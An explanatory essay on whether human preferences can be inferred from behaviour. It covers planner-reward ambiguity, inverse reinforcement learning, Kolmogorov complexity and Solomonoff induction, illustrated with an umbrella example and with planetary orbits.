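# Predicting people from the laws of physics and inferring what they want

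## The question and the terms it needs

People are physical objects that also want things, so we can explain what they do in two different ways. Suppose a man sees rain through his window and picks up an umbrella on his way out. The physical explanation is that light from the street reaches his retinas, ions cross the membranes of cells in his visual cortex, signals run down his arm, muscles shorten, and his fingers close round the handle. The everyday explanation is that he wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will keep the rain off. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and hopes "propositional attitudes", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes them as central to how people explain and predict one another every day.

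The neighbour's account needs both the belief and the desire. In *Belief, Desire, and Action*, the philosopher Colin McGinn uses the same example. He writes that a desire to stay dry will not lead anyone to take an umbrella unless they also believe that umbrellas keep people dry, and that the belief will not lead them to take one without the desire. This makes it harder to work out what the man believes and wants from watching what he does. A man who loved getting soaked and believed that umbrellas funnel rain onto the person underneath would pick up the same umbrella.

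### Obeying physics, predicting people, knowing what they want

An AI in the neighbour's place that watches people and prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones might settle on "humans follow the laws of physics" as its account of human behaviour, since few hypotheses are simpler or better confirmed. It is hard to say at once what the AI would have got wrong, partly because three claims are easy to confuse: that people obey physics, that physics is the best means of predicting people, and that anyone who knows the physics of a person thereby knows what that person wants.

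The dispute is over how to predict people and infer what they want. Nobody in it denies that people obey physics. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher whose work started the debate, reasons from that premise. He argues that because people are physical, brain surgery or some gentler manipulation could override any preferences they have, and he thinks this vulnerability alone means they are not fully rational.

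The man's wife can predict from a glance at the sky that he will take the umbrella, without knowing anything about his ion channels. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished a physical stance, which treats a thing as atoms under laws, from an intentional stance, which treats it as an agent with a goal. Armstrong's essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* applies the physical stance to the paths of planets and the intentional stance to a game of Go against the program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's chips obey physics, but nobody predicts how the game will end by tracking electrons. Which stance predicts better depends on what the observer can measure and compute, so physics may be the best predictor for some observers but not others.

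Armstrong describes a further "preference stance", which people take to find out what someone wants and perhaps provide it. He argues that predicting people successfully is not enough to establish what they want. In his extreme example, a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and predicts human behaviour perfectly could still conclude that humans are fully rational. He adds that "It would not be wrong", because he thinks "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation and never a fact about the world. The debate does not require so strong a thesis, since one can hold that behaviour doesn't settle what a person wants and still think there is a fact about what they want.

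### The umbrella in the vocabulary of rewards

Researchers discuss these questions in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes the framework that reinforcement learning shares with econometrics. The framework consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a probability for each state that may follow, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

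A **policy** is a rule that specifies, for every state, either the action an agent takes or a probability for each possible action. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pictures the complete human policy as a lookup table with an entry for every sequence of observations a person might make, including sequences that never occur. Nobody could compile such a table, but it is useful as the limit of what observing someone's behavior could provide. As Armstrong points out, an observer who has the whole policy learns nothing more by watching further.

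Suppose the umbrella man's world has only three kinds of morning. His policy is to take the umbrella if it is raining when he opens the door. He leaves it behind if the sky is clear, or if the sky is grey and the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of rain.

A **reward function** assigns a number to each action in each state to represent what the agent wants. Suppose the man's reward is −1 for carrying the umbrella and −10 for getting soaked. On a grey morning, when he has an 80 per cent chance of getting soaked without the umbrella, leaving it behind gives him an average reward of −8, compared with −1 for taking it. Under this reward function he should take the umbrella, but he leaves it behind.

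The gap between what he wants and what he does is explained by his **planner**, a map from reward functions to policies that contains all of a person's rationality, error and bias. This man's planner might be "choose the best action on the assumption that the weather will stay as it is". Given the reward function of someone who enjoys getting soaked, the same planner would produce a policy of never carrying an umbrella. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ produce a policy $\pi$ when $p(R) = \pi$. Such a **planner-reward pair** is compatible with a person if it produces that person's policy.

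More than one pair can do so. For example, the man might plan flawlessly but feel foolish carrying an umbrella when the pavement is dry, and that feeling counts for another 11 against carrying it.

| Morning | Short-sighted man: take / leave | Embarrassed man: take / leave | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raining | −1 / −10 | −1 / −10 | Takes it |
| Grey, 80% chance of rain | −1 / −8 | −12 / −8 | Leaves it |
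| Clear | −1 / 0 | −12 / 0 | Leaves it |

The short-sighted man and the embarrassed man behave identically every morning. When the sky is grey, a friend should urge the short-sighted man to take the umbrella, but the embarrassed man would find such a friend a nuisance.

**Regret** puts a size on the mistake. It is the value lost, by the true reward function, through acting on a policy other than the best one:

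$$\text{Regret}(s) = V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, and $V^{*}(s)$ is the most that any policy could achieve. If each morning is independent of the others, the short-sighted man's regret on a grey morning is −1 − (−8) = 7, and the embarrassed man's is zero. The same measure applies to anyone who acts on the man's behalf. If an assistant mistakes a short-sighted man for an embarrassed one and leaves the umbrella in the hall, it adds 7 to his regret each time.

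### Why a copy of the policy is not enough

**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to a paper by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. Imitation learning learns only the policy, from examples of states and actions, without needing to assume that the person acts well.

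Imitation is enough for many jobs, but not for a machine meant to help someone, because a copy of the person's policy includes the mistakes. An assistant that copied the umbrella man would go out unprotected on grey mornings, and a more accurate copy would do so more reliably. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the man, a machine needs information about which parts of his policy to keep and which to discard, and dividing the policy into a planner and a reward supplies it. Christiano therefore treats modelling human error as the central problem. He also doubts that writing down a model of error would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

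A second reason to want the reward function is that an assistant may have options that the man lacks. For example, it could move his first meeting to the afternoon, and his policy has no entry for that. Economists face the same difficulty when they ask about government measures that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been so high for so long that the past offers little guide to the effect of a cut. Economists therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used those preferences to work out how drivers would behave under other taxes.

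IRL has worked well on narrow tasks. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano accepts that IRL can succeed at tasks like this, because people drive more or less sensibly and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He does not expect the approach to carry over to designing a city or running a company.

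Behaviour is weak evidence of what a man wants, even if he never errs. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns an observer faces: the rewards, the man's beliefs about what follows from each action, and his discount factor. With three kinds of morning and two actions, their formula gives 22 unknowns, but his policy supplies only three numbers. Extra assumptions or experiments can make up for the missing information. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer who sees a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can recover the rewards up to a constant, but this depends on knowing the planner.

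### Simplicity in bits

An observer who doesn't know the planner might hope to use simplicity to choose between the short-sighted man and the embarrassed one. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit, but a machine needs a measure of simplicity to follow that advice.

The usual measure in theoretical work is **Kolmogorov complexity**. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines it as the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that prints a given object and then halts. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains that a string of a million 1s has low complexity because the program needs to contain little more than the number 1,000,000. The text of *Romeo and Juliet* has far higher complexity, because repeated words allow some compression but a tiny program is very unlikely to print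 the play. An object's intricate appearance is a poor guide to its complexity. The Mandelbrot set shows new detail at every magnification, yet a very short rule generates all of it. Most strings have no such rule, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

The definition extends from strings to functions, so it covers policies, planners and reward functions. One can ask for the shortest program that produces the umbrella man's policy, and for the shortest that produces a particular planner-reward pair.

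A **simplicity prior** turns length into probability. Before any evidence comes in, a hypothesis whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of

$$2^{-\ell}$$

This is the chance that a run of fair coin tosses, read as 0s and 1s, would spell out that program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. Observations then rule out hypotheses that predict wrongly, but they never change the odds between two hypotheses that make all the same predictions. Watching the man on more mornings therefore can't show whether he is short-sighted or embarrassed, and under a simplicity prior the more probable explanation is the pair with the shorter program.

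The choice of programming language looks like a loophole here. A language with a built-in command for "assume the weather stays as it is" would favour the short-sighted pair. The **invariance theorem** limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the complexities in the two languages. The reason is that a program in one language can begin with a compiler for the other, and the compiler has the same length whatever program follows it. For very long strings, a fixed constant soon stops mattering.

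The choice of language can matter a great deal when comparing two particular hypotheses. If the compiler runs to 10,000 bits, the theorem allows one language to favour the short-sighted pair by several thousand bits and another to favour the embarrassed pair by as much. Grünwald and Vitányi write that the theory makes meaningful statements about strings of increasing length, but they call it "not very meaningful" to say only that one object has a complexity of so many bits. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so an AI with a true simplicity prior is an idealisation, useful for asking what simplicity could settle if computing power were no obstacle.

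### Where the question arose

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann introduced the idealisation to the study of human preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which they first circulated in 2017 and presented the next year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They argued that neither a person's complete policy nor a preference for simple explanations picks out the right planner-reward pair, and that watching the person in more environments does not help. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues conclude from this result, in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), that any method must either assume how people get from rewards to behaviour, as most methods still do, or learn this from examples in which the rewards are already known.

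Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also writing on AI safety at the time, objected that the same reasoning would count equally against using Occam's razor to infer the laws of physics from the history of the universe. Few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on such grounds, so either the argument has a gap or wanting has some feature that planetary motion lacks.

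## How a simplicity prior selects a law of planetary motion

Kokotajlo's objection assumes that Occam's razor can find the laws of physics in a record of past events. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method that would do this in principle. It treats every possible explanation of the data as a computer program and predicts with all the programs that fit, giving shorter ones more weight. The data could be the positions of Mars on successive nights, written as a string of 0s and 1s.

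### Solomonoff induction step by step

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the method for readers outside computer science. It has four steps:

1. Choose a general-purpose programming language and list every program in it. Any string of 0s and 1s counts as a program, so most of the list does nothing useful.
2. Give each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$.
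3. Strike out every program whose output does not begin with the observations so far.
4. For each possible next observation, add up the weights of the surviving programs that print it next, and divide by the total weight of the survivors.

After a string of observations $x$, the total weight of the survivors is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that the program $p$ prints a string beginning with $x$ when it runs on the chosen machine $U$. The sum skips programs that only tack unused bits onto the end of a shorter one. The probability of the next observation $x_t$, given everything before it, is $M(x_{1:t})/M(x_{<t})$.

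Suppose only three programs survive, though a real list would be endless. A 10-bit program prints a 1 next, a 12-bit program prints a 0, and a 13-bit program prints a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the method gives a 1 a probability of 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If the next bit is a 0, the 10-bit and 13-bit programs drop out and the 12-bit program makes all the predictions from then on.

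The main attraction of the method is a theorem that limits how much it can get wrong. Suppose the observations follow a fixed rule whose shortest program is $K$ bits long. That program never drops out, so the total weight of the survivors never falls below $2^{-K}$. The total starts at 1 at most, and each observation multiplies it by the probability that the method gave to that observation. The method therefore can't go on giving low probabilities to what actually happens, or the total would fall through its floor. Taking logarithms turns this into a bound:

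$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K \ln 2$$

The left side adds up, over all time, one minus the probability the method gives to what actually happens. For a 300-bit rule, the sum is at most 208 however long the astronomer watches, so the method gives what actually happens a probability below one half at most 415 times.

Real measurements contain errors, so no simple rule fixes them exactly. A stronger theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978 covers data drawn at random from any probability distribution $\mu$ that a program can compute:

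$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Bigl[\sum_{x_t}\bigl(M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

Here $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the data. The squared gap between the method's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, has a finite average, and the bound on that average grows with the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the condition on $\mu$ very weak because every physical system they know of is computable.

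No computer can carry out the method, however. Step 3 requires knowing what every program will print, and when a program keeps running without printing, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print anything more. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook on algorithmic information theory gives a short proof, which he credits to Nohre, that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity either. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program $V$ that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than the length of $V$. But $V$ printed that string, so the string's complexity can't be greater than the length of $V$. A computer can only run more programs for longer, which raises its estimate of $M(x)$ towards the true value without ever showing how far off the estimate still is.

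### The two-part code

A scientist who has a few candidate laws in hand can still compare them. The **two-part code** scores a hypothesis $H$ on data $D$ by adding two lengths:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the law, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to correct its predictions until they reproduce the data exactly. If the law gives probabilities, an observation it gave probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode. Under a simplicity prior, the weight of a hypothesis after the data is its starting weight times the probability it gave the data, or $2^{-L(H)} \times 2^{-L(D \mid H)}$. The hypothesis with the smallest total, $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$, is therefore also the most probable.

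The figures in this example are invented. An astronomer records a planet's position to 10 bits, which is enough to tell 1,024 positions apart. A lookup table contains no law and uses the full 10 bits for every position. A circular orbit takes 150 bits to state and narrows each position to 16 possibilities, which leaves 4 bits of error per observation. An ellipse takes 300 bits, because the law must give its shape and orientation and the planet's changing speed, but it narrows each position to two possibilities, which leaves 1 bit of error per observation.

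| Observations ($n$) | Lookup table: $10n$ | Circle: $150 + 4n$ | Ellipse: $300 + n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 190 | 310 |
| 25 | 250 | 250 | 325 |
| 40 | 400 | 310 | 340 |
| 50 | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| 60 | 600 | 390 | 360 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 400 |

With fewer than 25 observations, the bare list is the shortest description. Between 25 and 50, the circle is shortest. At 50 the circle and the ellipse both take 350 bits, and beyond that the ellipse is shortest. The ellipse needs 3 fewer bits than the circle for each further observation, which multiplies the odds in its favour by 8. Ten observations past the tie, the odds are $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one.

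A simplicity prior thus favours the circle only while the ellipse's extra accuracy is worth less than the 150 extra bits the ellipse requires. A law can also fit the data by adding too much detail, and Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of the epicycles that Greek astronomers added to their circular orbits. They credit Copernicus with giving up the perfect circles, but he kept them when he moved the Sun to the centre, and Kepler later replaced them with ellipses.

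### A clause that no observation can test

Suppose someone adds 40 bits to the ellipse law to say that the Sun, the planets and the stars are all drifting together through absolute space, at a certain speed in a certain direction. Newton took this kind of claim seriously. He believed in absolute space, and in the *Principia* he hypothesized that the centre of the system of the world is at rest in it. Yet by his own laws, a steady drift of everything together would not change any position that an astronomer could measure.

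The ellipse with the clause costs $340 + n$ bits and the ellipse without it $300 + n$, so the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\text{ellipse} \mid D)}{P(\text{ellipse with clause} \mid D)} = \frac{2^{-(300+n)}}{2^{-(340+n)}} = 2^{40}$$

The odds against the clause are about a trillion to one before the astronomer has looked at the sky, and they are the same after a million years of records, because the number of observations cancels. The circle's 150-bit advantage disappeared within 50 observations. The law without the clause has a much smaller advantage, but it never disappears, because it comes entirely from the prior and no data bears on it.

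The trillion-to-one odds apply to one particular drift. If each of the $2^{40}$ ways of filling in the clause describes a different drift, their combined prior weight is $2^{40} \times 2^{-340} = 2^{-300}$, the same as that of the law without the clause. The prior is therefore a strong reason to doubt any particular claim about how fast the universe is drifting, but a much weaker reason to deny that it drifts at all.

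Solomonoff's theorems don't justify the odds against the clause, because they are about predictions and the two laws make the same predictions. An astronomer who only wants to know where Mars will be doesn't need to know which law is true. That matters only to someone who needs the answer for another purpose, as the umbrella man's friend needs to know whether the man is short-sighted or embarrassed.

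### Are simple laws more likely to be true?

The convergence theorems support a preference for simplicity less than they seem to. Rathmanner and Hutter derive them from a more general bound, which requires only that the prior not rule out the true rule. If the prior gives that rule a weight of $w$, the total error is at most $\ln(1/w)$, which equals $K \ln 2$ when $w = 2^{-K}$. An astronomer who disliked ellipses and gave the 300-bit law a weight of $2^{-1000}$ would therefore also converge on the right predictions, with a limit on total error of 693 instead of 208.

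Even so, some preference for short programs is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so they can't all have equal weight, and the weights can't keep rising with length. But this only limits the weights of very long programs, so someone could still give the most weight to a complicated law they favour.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give an argument that doesn't start with a preference for simplicity. It assumes that the world runs on some program of at most $\ell$ bits and that every string of exactly $\ell$ bits is equally likely. A program of $m$ bits begins $2^{\ell - m}$ of these strings, since the machine ignores whatever follows the program. With $\ell = 340$, $2^{40}$ strings begin with the plain ellipse law and only one contains the law with a given drift, which gives the trillion-to-one odds.

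One may well ask why the unused bits should count. The machine never reads them, so two strings that differ only there are the same program. Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam’s Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists’ Methodology*, raises this difficulty and claims a proof that avoids it. He admits only self-delimiting programs, which carry the information about their own length, so that the machine reads every bit. He then imagines an election in which each such program of exactly $n$ bits, for some very large $n$, has one vote if it reproduces the past observations $o$. It casts the vote for whatever it prints next. Short programs have no vote at all, yet the ratio of votes for prediction $a$ to votes for prediction $b$ is

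$$\frac{|V_n(oa)|}{|V_n(ob)|} = 2^{\,K(ob) - K(oa) \pm O(1)}$$

If the shortest program that prints the past data followed by $a$ is 30 bits shorter than the shortest one that prints the same data followed by $b$, then $a$ gets about a billion times as much weight as $b$, up to a constant factor.

The derivation starts with the shortest program that prints $oa$ and adds an instruction to read up to the $n$th bit and ignore the extra bits. Each way of filling those bits gives another program that votes for $oa$, so a shorter original program leaves more bits to fill and produces more votes. Leuenberger also proves an upper limit on the vote, which implies that these padded programs account for all of it, up to the constant factor. The machine now reads the padding, but the padding still doesn't affect the output, so anyone who objected to counting unused bits before has much the same reason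 to object here.

Leuenberger makes five assumptions: scientific models must be reproducible; a computer can carry out any clear set of instructions; nothing else limits what may count as a model; the untyped lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, is by common sense extremely simple; and science should be impartial. The argument depends most on the last assumption, which is his reason for counting every program equally.

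However, what counts as impartial depends on what one chooses to count, as an example in Rathmanner and Hutter's own treatise shows. Someone draws 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. One impartial observer gives equal weight to every possible number of black balls. Another gives equal weight to every possible sequence of draws. The second observer can never learn from the draws. Even after 999 black balls in a row, this observer gives the last ball a one-half chance of being black. An astronomer who gave equal weight to every possible history of the sky would likewise learn nothing from watching it. Someone who counts programs instead assumes from the start that regular histories, which more programs print, are more probable than irregular ones. This assumption is very close to what the proof was meant to establish.

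The constant also matters, and Leuenberger thinks it may be hundreds of bits, as similar constants are. If it were 400 bits, on the illustrative figures it would take 184 observations to guarantee that the ellipse beats the circle. He answers that the slack is no more likely to help one prediction than another and so cancels out on average, but this again relies on the assumption of impartiality. The election is also between predictions, so it could never choose between the ellipse law with the drift clause and the ellipse law without it.

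### The choice of language

The length of a law can differ between two programming languages by as much as the length of a compiler. If the laws being compared make different predictions, enough observations will outweigh this difference. In a language that made the ellipse another 150 bits longer, the ellipse would tie with the circle after 100 observations instead of 50. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of universal Turing machine.

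No such recovery is possible for the drift clause. A language could have a particular drift built in, so that a program for the plain ellipse law needs 40 extra bits to switch the drift off. In that language the odds would be a trillion to one in favour of the drift, and no observation would ever lower them.

The natural response is to insist on a simple language. Philosophers have objected that this is circular in two ways, since finding the simplest language requires a measure of simplicity, and explaining why the simplest is best requires Occam's razor. Leuenberger replies that common sense can recognise a simple language without a formal measure, and that the lambda calculus, whose only operation is a kind of cutting and pasting, is about as simple as a language can be. He also argues, without relying on the razor, that a simple language is preferable because one full of ready-made routines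 can hide a complicated law behind a short name. Markus Müller had tried to do without common sense by defining the most natural machines as those that other machines simulate most easily, but he proved that this approach could not work.

Leuenberger's reply seems enough to rule out a language with a built-in drift. It is less helpful when two languages that both look simple differ by 40 bits, and a 40-bit difference is enough to decide cases that no data can settle.

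Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a further problem with how defenders of the method answer two objections. One objection is that the prior depends on a choice of language, and defenders reply that the different priors converge as data comes in. The other is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders point to approximations that a computer can run. Neth argues that these replies conflict because the computable approximations do not always converge. Convergence may therefore answer the objection about language only for the ideal method, which nobody can use.

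### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Practical learning machines don't list programs by length. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has found the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences. Each sequence recorded the positions of the planets and the sun in a different solar system at intervals of a week or six months. The network learned to predict the next position, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

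To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that already relied on masses and distances would learn this easily. It did badly even on our own solar system, where they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was the inverse-square law, and three left out distance altogether. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

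Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had put together piecemeal rules of thumb. This is less surprising given that it was trained to predict positions. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, and Kepler's geometry would have predicted its positions as well as Newton's forces would. A near-perfect score on positions therefore could not show whether the network had learned Kepler's geometry, Newton's forces, or neither.

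*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the bins. The original network began with no information about which bins lay next to each other, and it never learned this well. In its representation of the bins, a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud of points, which is a poor basis for working out distances. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, using a simpler set of orbits with one planet and one time interval. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the positions during training fixed this.

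What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit), and the forces with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With two positions, they could read the forces better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the forces. In Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the current one and the one before, so two positions are enough to calculate a force but too few to fit an ellipse.

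This test differs from the earlier one. Vafa and colleagues warn that a quantity may be readable from a network's activity without the network using it, and Liu and colleagues do not report whether their two-position network could pass the test with new tasks. Liu and colleagues also concede that their method works only if the researcher knows what to look for. Their choice of a two-position window relied on prior knowledge too, because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The networks with longer windows predicted more accurately, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have kept the long window and ended up with Kepler's ellipses.

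## What short physical laws leave unsaid about one person

Two past positions are enough to calculate where a planet will be next, but a person is harder to predict. Suppose an AI has the correct laws of physics and watches the umbrella man open his door on a grey morning. To work out from physics alone whether he will take the umbrella, it also needs the state of the man and of anything that can affect him, and enough computing power to finish before he walks out.

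### How long are the laws?

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put the Kolmogorov complexity of the entire universe at "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics". He was guessing and gave no calculation. Readers on an online forum later tried to calculate the number, but their estimates are informal and none is based on a finished program.

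One approach is to count the bits needed to specify the constants of nature. Suitable units eliminate some constants; the speed of light, for example, becomes 1 if distances are in light-seconds and times are in seconds. About 26 pure numbers remain whatever the units. Specifying each one to between one part in a million and one part in a billion takes 20 to 30 bits, so together they take 520 to 780 bits, not counting the equations. The figure of 500 therefore looks too low, unless the constants follow from something simpler that nobody has found yet.

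Another contributor had written a simple simulation of the strong nuclear force in a few hundred lines of code. He thought the rest of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity, would add only a few more. The forum member who asked the question inferred an upper limit of a few dozen kilobits. A third person found that ready-made programs for solving some of the simpler equations in physics took up about a megabyte, and proposed that as a ceiling.

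Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a figure in between. He estimates that the Standard Model and gravity, with the mathematics they use, would fill about three pages of formal logic. A program to simulate them would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and the shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. He calls these numbers a rule-of-thumb guess. He also explains why constants with infinitely many digits need not make the laws infinitely long. In a typical smooth model, $n$ observations justify only about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per constant, plus a fixed amount, so a trillion observations justify about 20 bits.

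These estimates are all attempts at an upper limit. A working program proves that the laws are no longer than the program, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. Whether the laws take 500 bits or a megabyte hardly matters for predicting the umbrella man, because a description of him would be much longer than either.

### Why a simple universe has complicated parts

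A short program can print an enormous amount if it doesn't have to be selective. Arbital gives the example of a program that prints every possible book in order. It only has to count upwards, so it is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. A reader pointed out that "every possible book" has to mean something like every possible string of letters, so nearly all the books are gibberish.

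There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits, so giving a million-bit book's position in the list takes about a million bits, as much space as copying out the book. Compressing the play's text directly would give a shorter description.

Yudkowsky points out that the Earth has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the universe that contains it, because a program that prints all of history needs only the laws, while a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it. Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) suggests that computing every computable universe may take much less information than computing only ours.

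Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that the universe began in an easily described state. Laws only turn one state into the next, so the program must also include any detail of the first state that the laws don't imply. The forum member who asked about the 500 bits left the initial state out of his question because he presumed it would need so much data that the length of the laws would be negligible. Another member guessed that nobody will know how much data the initial state requires until physicists have a single theory of gravity and quantum mechanics.

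### Finding one man in the universe

If a theory can get shorter by covering more, then choosing the shortest theory could lead to one that covers everything and is useless. Hutter's remedy is to add the cost of finding the observer. A "complete theory of everything", in his sense, is a theory of the universe together with instructions for locating the person who is using it. Of two such theories, he prefers the one with the smaller total

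$$\text{Length}(i) + \text{Length}(e) + \text{Length}(l)$$

where $i$ is the initial conditions, $e$ is the rule by which the state changes, and $l$ is the observer's location.

His most extreme example, the "All-a-Carte" model, consists of the counting numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) joined into one string that begins 11011100101. Every finite string appears somewhere in it, including a full recording of our universe and a full record of the umbrella man's choices. A few lines of code can print the string, so it is a perfect and very short description of everything.

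Suppose someone uses this model to predict whether the man will take his umbrella tomorrow. His record over the last four mornings is 0010, where 1 means that he took it. The string 0010 occurs again and again in the model, and in the long run a 1 follows it exactly as often as a 0 does, because all strings of the same length are equally common. The prediction is therefore fifty-fifty, whatever the man has done before. An observer who knew the man's exact place in the string could read off what comes next, but to specify that place he would have to write out the whole record, including the part he wanted to predict. When Hutter adds the length of that specification, $\text{Length}(l)$, to the length of the theory, the theory goes from being the shortest to being the longest.

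In a universe like ours, finding the observer takes very few bits by comparison. Hutter supposes that the program has already generated the universe's history, so we can number the stars in order of birth. Roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have formed, so singling out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. A further 15 bits would pick out one morning in 80 years.

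So few bits are enough only if the universe is deterministic. Aaronson notes in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that one can specify any later state of a deterministic system by giving its initial state and the number of steps since then. If quantum events are truly random, each run of the program produces different stars and different people, so "person number 4,000,000,000 on the third planet" refers to a different person in each run. The description must then also record how the relevant chance events turned out.

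Hutter leaves this information out of the 111 bits and treats it separately, as a "huge" extra term. Yudkowsky counts it differently. He thinks of the universe as containing every quantum branch, and estimates that finding the Earth among them would take about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms. Most of the gap between their numbers is the information needed to specify chance outcomes, so the two disagree less than it seems.

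To avoid that problem, Schmidhuber proposes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that quantum events only look random, like the digits of π, and really come from a short program. If so, the decay times of widely separated neutrons should follow a hidden pattern. He concedes that there is no evidence of such a pattern, but suggests that perhaps nobody has looked for one systematically.

### Measuring him instead

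The AI at the neighbour's window can't use the 126 bits. They are an entry number in a list that exists only after someone has simulated the universe from the Big Bang to that morning. An observer who can't do this has to get every detail that matters by measuring the man.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, cites an estimate that puts the human brain's memory capacity at least in the petabyte range. A petabyte is $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 500 billion times Hutter's lower figure for the laws. Leuenberger expects a randomly assembled human mind to have a similar complexity. He argues that the mind of someone who really lived has a far shorter description, because one can give the laws and the person's location instead of the contents of the brain. He assumes a deterministic universe, and nobody can look up this short description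 either.

A petabyte covers only what the brain can store. A **microphysical model**, which predicts a system by following its particles or fields and has no terms for beliefs or wants, needs much more data. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and would contain about $10^{26}$ atoms if it were all water. Recording three numbers for each atom's position and three for its motion, at 20 bits per number, takes about $10^{28}$ bits, or roughly a trillion petabytes.

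What he does also depends on his surroundings. The phone may ring as he reaches for the door, or a neighbour may come past with a wet dog. Nothing travels faster than light, so to be certain of what he will do one second from now, an observer would need the state of everything within 300,000 kilometres, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. Almost none of it will make a difference, but the observer can't tell from the laws alone which parts to ignore.

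Small errors in these measurements also grow. In a chaotic system, they keep doubling until the forecast is worthless. If the error doubled every second, a forecast one minute ahead would need 60 extra bits for every number in the measurement. Molecules in a liquid collide on a scale of trillionths of a second, so their errors would double far faster. Quantum mechanics also limits how exactly anyone can know a particle's position and momentum together, so beyond a certain point there are no extra bits to measure. Chaos is a different problem from uncomputability, because a computer can follow a chaotic system for any chosen length of time if it starts with enough digits.

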